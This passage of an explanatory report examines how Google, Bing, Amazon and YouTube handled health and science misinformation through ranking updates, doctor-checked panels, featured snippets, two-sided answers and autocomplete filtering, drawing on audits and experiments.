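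Mercola (2019), in *Google buries Mercola in their latest search engine update*, wrote that the June change had "effectively removed" the site from Google's results. Sistrix found that the number of Mercola pages in Google's index stayed the same and only their positions changed. The site lost high rankings for activated charcoal and chlorophyll, but also for cucumbers and Earl Grey tea. A search for cucumbers carries little risk of medical misinformation, so Google's software seems to have marked down the publisher across many subjects, whatever a particular page claimed. However, Mercola's pet health section held up well enough that, after the update, Sistrix found the domain competing mainly with sites about animals.

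Mercola reported a 99% fall in traffic from Google, while Sistrix reported an 85% fall in visibility. Visibility measures how prominently a site appears in Google's results, and outsiders can estimate it for any site by checking rankings, without knowing whether anybody clicked. Traffic is the number of visits, which only Google and the site's owner can see, so outsiders can't verify Mercola's 99% figure. Sistrix's figure covers two years, while Mercola's covers a few weeks.

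Sistrix says its visibility index closely follows real traffic, but the two can differ even over the same few days. After the June 2019 update, the cryptocurrency news site CCN lost half its visibility score and 71% of its mobile traffic, according to Safehaven. Traffic could plausibly fall more than visibility because so few people look past the first page of results. Critics of Google often mixed the two measures. Nutraceuticals World's *Google Radically Restricts the Flow of Information on Alternative Healthcare* listed Mercola's 99% loss of traffic alongside an 81% loss of visibility at GreenMedInfo, another alternative health site.

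Neither number measures what people believed. Someone who no longer found Mercola through Google may have read the Mayo Clinic's page instead, or gone straight to Mercola's site or newsletter. The experiments on search results give some reason to expect that showing fewer unreliable pages would mislead fewer people, but nobody surveyed the visitors Mercola lost.

### Other engines, and a shop

If Google's changes worked, its results should have looked better than those of engines that had done less. Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Where the earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job* with an audit, a study that sends chosen queries to a system and records the results. In March and May 2021, their software simulated ordinary browsers in California, Ohio and London and entered six queries into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and the Russian engine Yandex. Three queries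 named conspiracy theories ("flat earth", "qanon" and "new world order") and three named subjects that attract them ("9/11", "illuminati" and "george soros"). Two people read the 375 different pages from the first page of results and judged whether each promoted a conspiracy theory, debunked one, only mentioned one, or did none of these.

Google returned almost no pages that promoted a conspiracy theory, except for a few results for "new world order" in the United States in May. Yandex returned the most. On Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, between a quarter and a half of the results for "flat earth" and "illuminati" promoted the theory. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo take some of their results from Bing, so the three engines are not independent.

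For most queries, Google returned about the same share of debunking pages as other engines. But it returned a larger share of pages that didn't mention conspiracy theories at all. Its users were therefore less likely to see the false claims, but no more likely to read why they were false.

Urman and colleagues suggest that Google's efforts against misinformation may explain its lead. That is reasonable, but they have no measurements from before 2017, so Google may already have been ahead. Of their search terms, only "flat earth" concerns a scientific question, and that question is easy to settle. The evidence on vaccines is thinner. In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, Juneja and Mitra (2021) cite an earlier comparison of results for "vaccines autism", in which Google returned 10% fewer anti-vaccine results than engines such as Bing and Qwant.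 They also cite a study of the Turkish version of Google in which 20% of the websites returned for "autism vaccine" had incorrect information.

Juneja and Mitra's own audit covered Amazon, where many people search for books and remedies. For 15 days they ran 48 vaccine-related queries, sorted the results by each of Amazon's five options, and collected 36,000 results. Of these, 10.47% were products that promoted health misinformation and 8.99% were products that debunked it. The misleading products tended to rank higher, especially when the researchers sorted by price or customer reviews. Sorting by newest arrivals brought up more of the debunking products.

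Amazon's recommendations made matters worse. When Juneja and Mitra created accounts that clicked on misleading products, Amazon filled their home pages with similar ones. Accounts that also added such a product to the shopping basket saw less misinformation there than accounts that only clicked. Juneja and Mitra urged Amazon to hold vaccine searches to a higher standard than other searches, which is essentially what Google's YMYL label does. A shop's usual signs of quality are a poor substitute for such a standard, because a book claiming that vaccines cause autism can have hundreds of enthusiastic reviews.

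### Objections, and Google's replies

Site owners complained that they couldn't find out what they had done wrong. Google published the rater guidelines in full in 2015, but not the signals its software used or their weights. After the August 2018 update, it told owners that there was "no 'fix'" beyond building great content. It said nothing was wrong with the pages that had fallen, because the update had raised others that were previously "under-rewarded". This was little help to an owner whose business had just lost half its visitors. Google had a reason to withhold some details, because it had already found website owners who read the guidelines and then wrote reviews to improve their own reputations. Signs of trust are easy to copy; for example, Mercola's article attacking the June 2019 update was labelled "Fact Checked".

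Small sites also worried that a system built on reputation would favour sites that already had one. Google told its raters not to treat a lack of information about a small organisation's reputation as a sign of low quality, but the software may have behaved differently. When Haynes searched for alternative health and nutrition topics in 2019, large, well-known health sites filled most of the first pages. MPA Media, a publisher for alternative health practitioners, reported that two small site owners had each lost half their traffic, although neither was ready to blame Google. No one seems to have counted how many accurate small sites lost out.

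Mercola mainly objected to judging websites by reputation. In the second part of the article, which the blog Fluoride Information (2019) reposted, he criticised raters' use of Wikipedia for this purpose and accused Wikipedia of censorship. Raters did use Wikipedia, though Google also sent them to news reports, professional societies and independent reviews. The objection has some force, because reputation is evidence of accuracy but isn't the same thing. Sullivan more or less conceded this when he said that machines can't judge accuracy. Google's defence has to be that reputable medical sources are right far more often than their critics, but that defence is weaker where good evidence is new. Haynes advised clients to compare their claims with those of medical sites that Google trusts. That is sound advice for keeping a ranking, but it could discourage an honest site from reporting a finding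 before the big sites do.

Urman and colleagues question whether a search engine should limit what people find at all. In their view, the answer depends partly on the kind of democracy a society wants. They also warn that governments in undemocratic states can use the same tools to bury criticism, whether or not it is true.

### Users who went elsewhere

People who wanted the pages that Google had pushed down could use another engine. Williams and Carley (2025), in *How alt-tech users evaluate search engines*, looked for such people on the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum popular with the far right. They found 1,218 comments, posted between January 2018 and July 2024, that compared at least three search engines and recommended one or more. Yandex came out best in 322 comments and worst in 213, while Google came out best in 139 and worst in 298.

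Some of these users ran their own audits with the opposite goal. One searched for "vaccine injuries" on ten engines, complained that Google returned "a bunch of fact-checker garbage results" and praised Yandex. Others tested the engines with queries about COVID-19 vaccines or ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug widely promoted as a COVID-19 treatment. The comparisons peaked when lockdowns began in 2020 and again during the vaccine rollout in spring 2021, although much of the first peak came from one thread posted 45 times.

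Judging by the results that Urman and colleagues recorded, conspiracy theories were easy to find on Yandex. Williams and Carley point out that the search engine also often favours Russian propaganda. A group of investors with close ties to the Kremlin bought it in 2024.

Still, these comments show what users advised, but not how many people followed the advice. Williams and Carley didn't measure anyone's searches, and the rankings they extracted with a language model matched those of human readers only moderately well. Many of the users disliked Google for reasons unrelated to health or science, mostly antisemitic ones, and some were concerned about privacy. A person who reads 4chan for advice on search engines is also unlikely to resemble the parent who typed "vitamin K shot" into Google in 2018 and accepted the first result.

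## What happened when the search engine answered health questions itself?

Even after ranking changes, people still had to choose a page and read it. Google also answered some health questions directly on the results page, in panels that doctors checked and in featured snippets that software copied from web pages.

### Facts checked by doctors

Google first tried answering health questions itself in February 2012, when it began listing possible conditions when someone searched for a symptom, such as pain on the right side of the abdomen. Software alone compiled the list from whatever web pages said about that symptom. Zeiger (2012) warned users in *Improving health searches, because your health matters* that the list was "not authored by doctors".

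In February 2015, Google introduced health panels, which appeared when someone searched for a common condition such as pink eye. Each panel listed the condition's symptoms and treatments, how common it was, whether it was contagious and which ages it affected. A team of doctors compiled the facts for Google, and doctors at the Mayo Clinic then checked them. Search Engine Land's *Google Introduces Rich Medical Content Into Knowledge Graph* put the average at 11.1 doctors per fact. In September 2015, Google said the panels would soon cover more than 900 conditions, over twice as many as at launch. It also added a printable version, which doctors had asked for.

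In June 2016, Google returned to symptom searches, which made up about 1% of all searches. Pinchin (2016), in *I'm Feeling Yucky :( Searching for symptoms on Google*, explained that health pages tended to lead people from mild symptoms to "scary and unlikely conditions". A search for "headache on one side" now produced a short list that included migraine, sinusitis and the common cold. As in 2012, software collected conditions from web results, but it now compared them with the information that doctors had compiled for the panels. Doctors reviewed the text on each symptom, but experts from Harvard Medical School and the Mayo Clinic evaluated the lists of conditions for only a sample of searches, so a user could get a list that no doctor had seen.

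Google said that its health answers were not medical advice and that people should always consult a professional. Mayo Clinic added, in *Mayo Assists Google in Providing Quick, Accurate Symptom and Condition Information*, that symptom search was not a diagnostic tool, although the feature turned symptoms into a list of possible illnesses. When the panels reached Australia, the Australian Medical Association cautiously welcomed them in *Search engine promotes verified medical information*, and one of its doctors repeated that they were "information only". Google still uses a disclaimer with the AI-written answers that now appear above the results, but Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, accuses the company of making it too easy to miss.

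The panels gave doctor-checked facts about illnesses, including measles, which Google suggested as a search to try. But they didn't cover vaccination, which was among the subjects people argued about most. In January 2016, Ludolph and colleagues found that a search for "vaccination" still brought up a box of text from Wikipedia. The harder definition in their experiment also came from Wikipedia. It scored -12.1 on a standard readability formula, where higher scores mean easier text, while the plain definition from the WHO scored 23.7.

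### Passages copied by software

Featured snippets could appear on almost any subject. *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022) cites an estimate that snippets appeared in 13% to 27% of searches. Software extracted each snippet from a web page, so the snippet could be wrong even when the page was right.

In the clearest case, from October 2021, people who asked Google what to do after a seizure could get a snippet advising them to "Hold the person down or try to stop their movements" and to put something in the person's mouth. The source page had listed these as things not to do. The snippet also kept the page's warning about tooth and jaw injuries. According to PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation*, The Verge confirmed the error at the time, and the snippet was gone about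 three months later.

A question with a false premise caused another error. When someone searched for "why is 5G dangerous?", Google quoted an article in a way that misrepresented its conclusion, and the site's founder complained to Danny Sullivan. Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google handled similar questions about vaccines better, showing results that rejected the premise.

Mistakes like these are harder to catch on a smart speaker, which reads out one answer with no other results beside it. In 2018, a Mashable reporter asked Amazon's Alexa about the trails behind aircraft. Alexa said plainly that they were chemical or biological agents sprayed in secret government programmes, the same chemtrails theory that filled so many of Allgaier's YouTube searches. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) recount the case in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*.

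Birkun and Gautam (2023), in *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, looked for errors more systematically. They ran ten Google searches about bleeding, chest pain, choking, seizures and people who had stopped breathing. From each they collected the featured snippet and up to ten answers to the related questions that Google lists under "People also ask". They set aside about two-thirds of the 98 answers, mostly because the text didn't address the question. They then removed duplicates and compared the remaining 27 with the Red Cross's international first aid guidelines.

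Eighteen of the 27 answers included advice that contradicted the guidelines, such as baking soda for chest pain, or that only a trained person should follow, such as applying a tourniquet. Three included advice to call an ambulance, but all three gave the American number, 911, although the researchers had set the search region to the United Kingdom. Twenty-two of the 27 source pages gave an emergency number.

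Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a few sentences can't cover a whole checklist. The count of 18 also covers both dangerous advice and advice that is only too advanced. But the software usually didn't tell people to call an ambulance, which takes one sentence.

The errors are more telling because none of this first aid is contested science. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) cites earlier research in which health snippets came mostly from reliable sites, including the Mayo Clinic's. Better ranking would not have prevented the seizure error, because the page Google chose had the right advice.

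### Google's repairs

In 2018, Google published an account of what had gone wrong with snippets. It admitted that it had deserved criticism the previous year for snippets such as one that said "women are evil" and another that said Barack Obama was planning a coup. The company blamed its software for giving too little weight to authority on "rare and fringe queries", which is close to a description of a data void. It added more examples of misleading pages and unsupported conspiracy theories to the guidelines for its quality raters. It also improved its detection of searches that tended to bring up poor material, and might show no snippet for them.

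Leaving the answer box empty was probably the most useful of these measures, since a search engine doesn't have to present one of its results as the answer.

Other errors occurred when a snippet answered a question similar to the one asked. A search for how the Romans told the time at night produced a snippet about sundials. The source page mentioned water clocks, but far more pages discussed sundials, so the software rated sundials as the more likely answer. Google corrected the answer and considered showing, above each snippet, the question it actually answered.

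Google cited a test by the marketing firm Stone Temple that found snippets and similar formats 97.4% accurate, which means about one answer in 38 was wrong. The figure includes facts from Google's own database, so it doesn't measure how often the copied passages were wrong, let alone the medical ones.

Under Google's current policy, which goes further than the repairs of 2018, snippets on medical, scientific, historical and civic subjects should not contradict well-established or expert consensus. If a site's snippets break the rules often enough, Google stops taking any from it. The policy doesn't apply to the ordinary listings below, so a page that Google won't quote as an answer can still rank first among the links. Google finds violations through automated systems and user reports. Sullivan admitted that machines can't judge accuracy, so the reports presumably matter a good deal, but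 people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to report it.

### Two answers to one question

The 2018 account also described a problem caused less by bad sources than by the wording of searches. Searching for "are reptiles good pets" returned a snippet in favour of reptiles, while "are reptiles bad pets" returned one against, because the software selected the passage that best matched the wording. This is the narrow search effect that Leung and Urminsky studied, but with one answer instead of a page of results. Google said it was exploring ways to show several answers together.

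In December 2017, Microsoft announced that Bing would show two viewpoints, such as benefits and drawbacks, when reputable sources offered both. A member of the Bing team explained the idea in Microsoft's *Toward a more intelligent search* with a story about feeling dizzy in a hot yoga class. A search for "is hot yoga good for you" had returned a passage promising weight loss and "radiant skin", which reads like a studio's advertising. Replacing "good" with "bad" returned a passage about the dangers.

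To build a double answer, Bing first selected passages from pages it rated as relevant and authoritative. A neural network then grouped the passages by similarity and by sentiment, meaning whether each sounded positive or negative about the subject. Bing then ranked the passages in each group and showed the best from each side. The sentiment step was difficult because ordinary classifiers labeled a sentence about coffee helping people "burn more fat" as negative, based on the words "burn" and "fat".

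Alphr's *Fake news is Bing's golden opportunity to take on Google* describes the result as two equally weighted answers with a small "vs" icon between them. This seems fair for coffee or hot yoga, and the format would also suit the question of whether to attempt climate engineering.

On a settled question, the same layout would create false balance, the impression that two positions have similar support when the evidence strongly favours one. VentureBeat's *Bing starts using AI to highlight different perspectives for controversial topics* presented the feature as a tool for controversial topics, and vaccines and climate change are controversial in public. As a safeguard, Microsoft drew both sides from authoritative pages. Jordi Ribas, the head of Bing, said in TechRadar's *search engines have a responsibility to get people out of their bubbles* that some queries have a single answer. If the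 filter on sources worked perfectly, a question about vaccines and autism would produce passages supporting only one position, and Bing would have no opposing view to show.

That relies heavily on the filter, and sentiment is a poor test of disagreement even among good sources. A health agency that recommends a vaccine also publishes a list of its side effects. Software could classify a passage from that list as negative and present it as contradicting a positive passage from the same agency. Ludolph and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their experiment. The Wikipedia box linked to an article with sections on side effects and controversy, which they thought might have worried readers who clicked through from the definition.

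A pair of short passages also leaves out how much evidence supports each one. "Most trials found no benefit, and one small trial did" is a useful answer, but a passage from each side with "vs" between them conveys it poorly. Microsoft's announcements contain no data on how the double answers affected people's beliefs.

### Clicks, votes and knowledge

Many people read the answer and don't click through to a site. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of 112 million queries in which people clicked the first ordinary result 26% of the time when there was no snippet and 19.6% of the time when there was one. *Google the Gatekeeper* (Gleason, Hu and colleagues, 2023) examined 477,485 results pages from 1,756 people's own searches. Some of the extra features on the page reduced clicks and kept people there longer, while others sent more of them to Google's own sites. Fewer clicks may mean that people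 found what they needed, which search researchers call "good abandonment". But a search would also end without a click if someone read the seizure snippet and rushed off to hold a person down.

The experiments by Epstein and colleagues come closest to showing how answer boxes affect opinions, although they concern voting, not health. American participants read short biographies of two candidates for prime minister of Australia, about whom they knew almost nothing, and said which they would vote for. They then researched the candidates on an imitation of Google and chose again. Some saw an answer box that declared one candidate better. In the first experiment, the search results favoured the same candidate as the box. In the second, the results alternated between favouring one candidate and the other.

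| Search results | Answer box | Shift in votes towards the favoured candidate | Average clicks on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | None | 44.1% | 4.25 |
| Slanted | Slanted the same way | 48.7% | 3.35 |
| Balanced | None | No favoured candidate | 4.00 |
| Balanced | Slanted | 38.6% | 3.45 |

When the search results were already slanted, the box added little, and the difference could be due to chance. When the results were balanced, the box alone moved votes by 38.6%. The same people's preferences moved by less than one point on an 11-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is similar to the effect of AI summaries on health attitudes in the study by Xu and colleagues. Participants' ratings of how likeable and trustworthy the candidates were did not change reliably, perhaps because the box contained so little information.

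The abstract's claim that answer boxes can reduce both clicks and search time overstates the results. Clicks fell significantly only in the first experiment, by 21%, and search time did not change significantly in either experiment.

A third experiment, with 1,138 people, replaced the search page with a simulated voice assistant. A single slanted answer shifted votes by more than 40%, and a series of them by more than 65%.

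The candidates were unfamiliar and the answer boxes were blatantly biased, so opinions on health may well move less. However, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) report in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* that earlier research had found that snippets strongly affected attitudes and beliefs. They also describe heavy trust in snippets on debated questions that science can answer.

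Researchers have studied the doctor-checked panels much less. *Health Cards for Consumer Health Search* (Jimmy, Zuccon and colleagues, 2019) compared people who searched with and without such panels in a laboratory. The researchers called it the first thorough study of the panels, and it came four years after Google launched its own. The panels made searching easier and helped people who knew less make well-informed decisions. No published study seems to have measured whether Google's own panels changed what the public knew, or whether people who saw them went to a doctor when they should have or stayed at home when they could.

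Research on health searches in general gives a rough idea of what to expect. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, a representative sample of Americans read a description of a patient, then judged what was wrong and how urgently the patient needed care. Searching the internet was associated with modestly better diagnosis but no change in judgements of urgency, which decide whether somebody sees a doctor. It was not associated with more anxiety either. Google had given anxiety as its reason for introducing symptom search, but the feature had been available for years by then, so the finding may not apply to searches made before it.

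Google collected some evidence of its own by automatically asking users, after a symptom search, whether the results had been helpful. Such ratings may be a poor measure of accuracy or understanding. In Ludolph's experiment, participants rated the boxes' usefulness at 24 out of 36 on average, and those who read the harder definition rated it about as highly as the others rated theirs.

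## Did autocomplete spread false claims, and what did filtering it cost?

Autocomplete makes suggestions while someone is still typing a question, so it can affect what they ask, whereas rankings and answer boxes appear after the question is typed. Google introduced autocomplete in 2004 as Google Suggest. Google estimated that by 2018 it reduced typing by about a quarter.

### How a prediction gets onto the list, and off it

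Google's software bases its predictions on common past searches, what is trending at the time, and the user's language, location and search history. Sometimes it predicts a single word from patterns of wording across the web.

Google filters its autocomplete list in two stages, so the list doesn't simply rank popular searches. Automated systems first try to catch predictions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, or that lead to such pages. They also hold back predictions unlikely to return much reliable content, such as unconfirmed rumours after a news event. Staff then remove what the software missed, along with close variations, and users can report predictions they object to. One current rule bars "potentially medically hazardous health claims". People can still type a filtered phrase in full and get results. Bing filters spam, adult and offensive content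 from its suggestions, according to *Query sampler*.

Google says predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", though it concedes that people may take them that way. Much of the confusion comes from grammar. Someone who types "climate change" might see "climate change conference", which names a topic. But any ending to "climate change is" makes a sentence, and "climate change is a hoax" is a false one. The prediction shows only that people typed those words, and some of them may have been looking for a rebuttal. The user sees a statement with no source or sign of who believes it. Most of the known examples come from openings with words like "is" and "are", where predictions most resemble claims, so they are weaker evidence about an ordinary search for symptoms.

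### A missing prediction in 2009

An early dispute about science concerned a missing autocomplete suggestion. In November 2009 someone leaked emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and sceptics named the affair "climategate". On 28 November a user complained on Google's help forum that typing "Cli" produced no suggestions, while Bing put "ClimateGate" at the top of its list. Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Google Censoring Climategate?* (2009) reports that the term had appeared on Google by 2 December but was gone again on 7 December, as a major UN climate conference opened in Copenhagen. When the term appeared, a Google employee wrote that the company had done nothing to limit it and that new phrases take time to show up consistently.

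Writing for the National Association of Scholars, a conservative American academic group, Ricketts noted in *Googlegate?* that Google offered at least a dozen suggestions for "global warming" and none for "climategate". Ricketts acknowledged that this might be coincidence, but wondered whether Google saw no need to help "global warming deniers".

The employee's explanation accounts for why the suggestion appeared late, but not why it disappeared while the phrase was still popular. Its disappearance doesn't show that anyone at Google removed it, since the employee had warned that suggestions come and go automatically. But outsiders had no way to check, and Danny Sullivan, then still a journalist, asked Google to be more consistent about how, when and why it showed suggestions.

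### Offensive and false predictions, 2016 to 2018

Seven years later, the complaint was about predictions Google did show. Daring Fireball's *It's the Equivalent of Going Into a Library and Asking a Librarian* (2016) quotes the journalist Carole Cadwalladr's account of typing "are jews" into Google that December and getting four predictions, the last of them "are jews evil?" Google said it acted within hours of hearing about the problem. Jewish News' *Google removes 'are Jews evil' from search suggestions* reported that Google removed that prediction and some about women, but "are Muslims bad" remained.

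The Guardian then published a dozen more examples, including the claim that climate change is a hoax, in an article reprinted in The Irish Times as *How Google's search algorithm spreads false information with a rightwing bias*. Land Art Generator, a site about art and renewable energy, repeated the climate search and got the same result. Brittan Heller of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, told the Guardian that extremists had traditionally tried to influence Google with large numbers of biased searches. Such searches could influence predictions, given how the software makes them, but so could ordinary curiosity about a well-known slogan. The article had no evidence of which was behind the climate example, and a dozen hand-picked cases can't show how common such predictions were.

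Offensive predictions about race, religion and gender were still easy to find in early 2018, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Autocomplete Still Makes Vile Suggestions*. Google already removed predictions that were hateful towards people because of race, religion, disability and similar characteristics. That April, it extended the policy to hatred or prejudice against any individual or group. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Autocomplete Search Prediction Changes* (2018) also lists violence, sexual content, dangerous activity, spam, piracy and legal requests as grounds for removal.

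A claim that was merely false didn't fit any of these categories. "Climate change is a hoax" doesn't attack a group or put readers in immediate danger, so probably no rule covered it. A false cure might have counted as dangerous, though the rule on hazardous health claims is not on the 2018 list.

By June 2019, the image-sharing site Pinterest had blocked certain health terms from autocomplete and stopped showing any results for some vaccine searches, according to *Unhesitant about vaccines*, slides by its policy manager, Ozoma (2019). Blocking results is much stronger than blocking autocomplete, because users can't get around it by typing the full phrase.

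There are few records of what autocomplete suggested about vaccines. *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020) used Amazon's suggestions for "vaccine" and "vaccination" as one source for a list of 29 common searches. The list included "vaccine illusion", which the researchers expected to return misinformation, but that phrase may have come from their other source.

### COVID-19 predictions in 76 countries

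There is far more data on the first months of the pandemic. For *COVID19 is_*, Houli, Radford and Singh (2021) wrote a program that sent Google the phrases "coronavirus is", "corona virus is" and "COVID-19 is", using the country codes of 76 countries. It ran on 35 days between 25 March and 14 May 2020. Of the 21,133 predictions it collected, 5,056 (24%) matched the researchers' list of 15 conspiracy-related themes.

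That share depends on a broad definition of a conspiracy theory. The most common theme was "man-made", with 1,421 predictions, followed by "not bad", with 979. It was dangerous to tell people in April 2020 that the virus was not bad, but the phrase doesn't imply a plot. "Man-made" and "made in lab" are stronger claims than a laboratory leak, since a laboratory can also leak a natural virus, but scientists had not settled the virus's origin. Without these three themes, the share falls to 12%. Most of the rest are claims that the virus was a weapon, a distraction, a lie, exaggerated or not real.

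The comparison between countries is weaker. The share ranged from zero in Brazil, Germany and Italy to 38% in 13 countries, but those 13 had identical totals of 717 predictions and 274 matches each, so Google was probably returning the same list for all of them. The program also typed in English for every country, from a server in Virginia, so the zero for Brazil is weak evidence of what Brazilians saw when they typed in Portuguese.

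Houli and colleagues argue that autocomplete helped the theories spread like a contagion. They counted predictions, though, and had no data on who saw or clicked on them.

When the researchers ran the program again later, they found no conspiracy-related predictions in any of the 76 countries. They attribute this to Google's removals, which suggests that filtering can work well on a narrow set of phrases. If they used the same list of themes, the predictions "man-made" and "made in lab" had also disappeared. The researchers were comfortable with such removals. They agree with the philosophers Miller and Record, who distinguish finding what one is looking for from being "involuntarily informed that certain information exists", and don't regard leaving out a suggestion as censorship.

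### English and Spanish

Google's autocomplete predictions about the coronavirus were worse in Spanish than in English. For *Online Autocompletes Are More Likely to Yield COVID-19 Misinformation in Spanish*, a Rutgers University team collected predictions for 60 days from 12 March 2020. "Coronavirus is a lie" appeared twice in English, and its Spanish equivalent 35 times. English predictions for "hand sanitizer is" included "bad" but also "safe" and "preferable to hand washing", while in Spanish "malo" (bad) was often the only prediction.

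*Language disparities in pandemic information* (Singh, Valera and colleagues, 2024), the formal version of the study, covers searches in New York, where English and Spanish speakers live in the same city. The disparity may be partly due to there being fewer searches in Spanish. For some COVID-19 terms, English predictions outnumbered Spanish ones three to one, according to Rutgers Health's *Google Search Predictions Increased Pandemic Fears, Anxiety for Spanish Speakers*, and one bad prediction stands out more on a short list. Google may also have built better filters for English, but the researchers couldn't see them.

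In the Rutgers researchers' follow-up focus groups with 29 people, participants said the Spanish predictions caused fear and stress. They were also sceptical of autocomplete in general, so they may have been less easily influenced than the researchers feared. Focus groups can't show whether anyone washed their hands less.

### Do suggestions change what people search for, or believe?

The removal of "are Jews evil?" from autocomplete in December 2016 gave researchers a rough natural experiment. *Hidden Hate* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2019) compared British searches in the 12 months before and after. The share of questions about Jews that asked whether they were evil fell by about 10%, which Stephens-Davidowitz attributes to the removal.

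The report had no comparison phrase to show what would have happened anyway, and it found that antisemitic searches in Britain were heading towards a low point, which could exaggerate the effect. But the newspaper coverage must also have led some curious readers to type the phrase themselves, which would hide part of the effect. An effect of around a tenth is believable, and it would mean that most people who asked the question did so without Google suggesting it.

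Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) make much larger claims in *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*. They used the same Australian election test as in the answer-box experiments, but with 661 Americans. Participants saw one candidate's name in a search bar with four suggestions below it. Clicking a positive suggestion led to results favouring that candidate, and clicking a negative one led to results favouring the opponent. A control group went straight to slanted results.

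| Suggestions | Shift in votes towards the candidate |
|---|---|
| None | 37.1% |
| Four positive | 35.6% |
| Three positive, one negative | 1.8% |
| Four negative | -43.4% |

Epstein and colleagues conclude that a search company could use suggestions to turn a 50/50 split among undecided people into a 90/10 split. But in their experiment, the slanted search results persuaded people, and the suggestions only determined which results each person saw. On a real search engine, a negative suggestion might lead to a balanced page or a rebuttal.

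The clicks are more informative than the votes. A single negative suggestion among four drew more than 40% of the clicks, while an even split would have given it 25%. *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online* (Epstein, 2017) reported that, in earlier tests, a negative term drew more clicks the higher it appeared on the list, and that words like "suicide" drew more than words like "holiday". "Hoax" and "dangerous" are also negative, so predictions containing them may attract more than their share of attention.

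The caffeine experiments by Leung and Urminsky show the next step, in which a one-sided query changes someone's opinion. An autocomplete prediction could plausibly lead someone to such a query. Researchers have tested these steps separately, but no experiment seems to have shown people real predictions about a scientific question and then measured what they believed afterwards.

In two experiments with 2,582 people, AI suggestions that completed participants' sentences as they wrote essays shifted their attitudes, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The effect may not carry over to search autocomplete, because writing an argument takes more commitment than clicking a search phrase.

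### The lab-leak predictions of 2021

At a Wall Street Journal health conference on 9 June 2021, a Journal reporter said that Google didn't complete "coronavirus lab leak" as it did other searches. David Feinberg, the head of Google's health division, replied that clinicians on the search team tried to avoid "leading people down pathways that we would find to be not authoritative information". Business Insider's *Google isn't blocking searches for the 'lab leak' theory* (2021) also reported Google's statement that it had no blanket ban and that autocomplete did suggest "lab leak theory" to some users who typed "lab leak".

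The timing was awkward because in late May President Biden had given US intelligence agencies 90 days to gather evidence on the virus's origin. The WHO had reported that the virus probably reached humans through an animal, but some scientists, including David Relman of Stanford University, had publicly asked for more research into a possible laboratory leak.

Google would have had a better case for filtering a year earlier. *Different platforms, different plots?*, a study of the Russian search engine Yandex, classed claims that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory as conspiracy theories in April and May 2020 because they accused powerful people without credible evidence. Academic consensus at the time held that such an origin was highly unlikely, but the researchers acknowledged that evidence might later support the claims. A filter can't include that caveat, and someone has to remember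 to revise it.

Google's stated policy didn't fit the case well either. A spokesperson said its systems avoided predictions that could lead to "serious or acute physical harm". A prediction about drinking bleach fits that description, but it is hard to see how reading about where a virus came from would injure anyone. Feinberg also said Google wanted people to see health authorities first in the results. If the ranking worked that way, someone who clicked on "coronavirus lab leak" would have reached a page headed by the WHO or the CDC, and the filter would have added little protection.

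Google's filter kept very little information from users, since they could type a few more letters and search as usual. Some social media companies had gone further and removed posts that said the virus was man-made. The filter probably did more harm to trust in Google, because the company appeared to have taken a side while the government was still investigating, but nobody seems to have measured that harm.

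### Searches about the attempt on Donald Trump's life

A filter can also go out of date suddenly. On 13 July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. More than two weeks later, Google was still working to fix autocomplete's failure to predict searches about the shooting. Elon Musk had also drawn attention to a search for Trump's name that brought up "Donald Duck". Google told Fortune (2024) that its protections against predictions about political violence had been "working as intended" before the shooting.

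Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, gave a fuller explanation in a letter to Senator Roger Marshall on 12 August. Google's systems blocked predictions about hypothetical violence against current political figures but allowed them for historical ones, which is why searches about President Truman behaved differently. A prediction about assassinating Trump would have been inappropriate before the attempt on his life on 13 July, but afterwards the same rule kept one of the year's biggest news stories out of autocomplete. Isakowitz called the systems "out-of-date" and said Google had begun to improve the whole category.

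A separate bug caused the trouble with "President Donald", and it also affected searches for Barack Obama and other past presidents of both parties. Typing "vice president k", the start of a search for Kamala Harris, produced no predictions either. This supports Google's denial of political bias, but a user who tried only Trump's name would have found two faults that both seemed to show bias against him.

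Google had faced the opposite accusation in 2016, when Epstein claimed that it was hiding negative predictions about Hillary Clinton. Google replied that it filtered offensive or disparaging words after anyone's name. If people search for damaging things about one candidate more than the other, such a filter removes more from that candidate's list and can look partisan even though it treats everyone alike. Google now discloses on its help page that it filters predictions, but the search box doesn't show when it has done so. A user who sees an empty list therefore can't tell whether the cause is an outdated rule, a software bug or a deliberate decision.

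## Did YouTube's information panels reach and inform viewers?

YouTube's information panels were visible to users, unlike Google's autocomplete filter. They left the video or search result in place and added a few lines of text with a link to an outside source. YouTube says the panels are meant to give viewers context so they can make their own decisions. That can work only if a panel appears where a viewer needs it, and the viewer reads it and understands what it is for.

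### Seven topics, chosen in private

YouTube announced the panels in March 2018, a month after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Videos on the site had claimed that the survivors were "crisis actors" (Godinez and Mustafaraj, 2024, *YouTube and Conspiracy Theories*). The panels were to show text from Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica, although YouTube hadn't told Wikipedia in advance.

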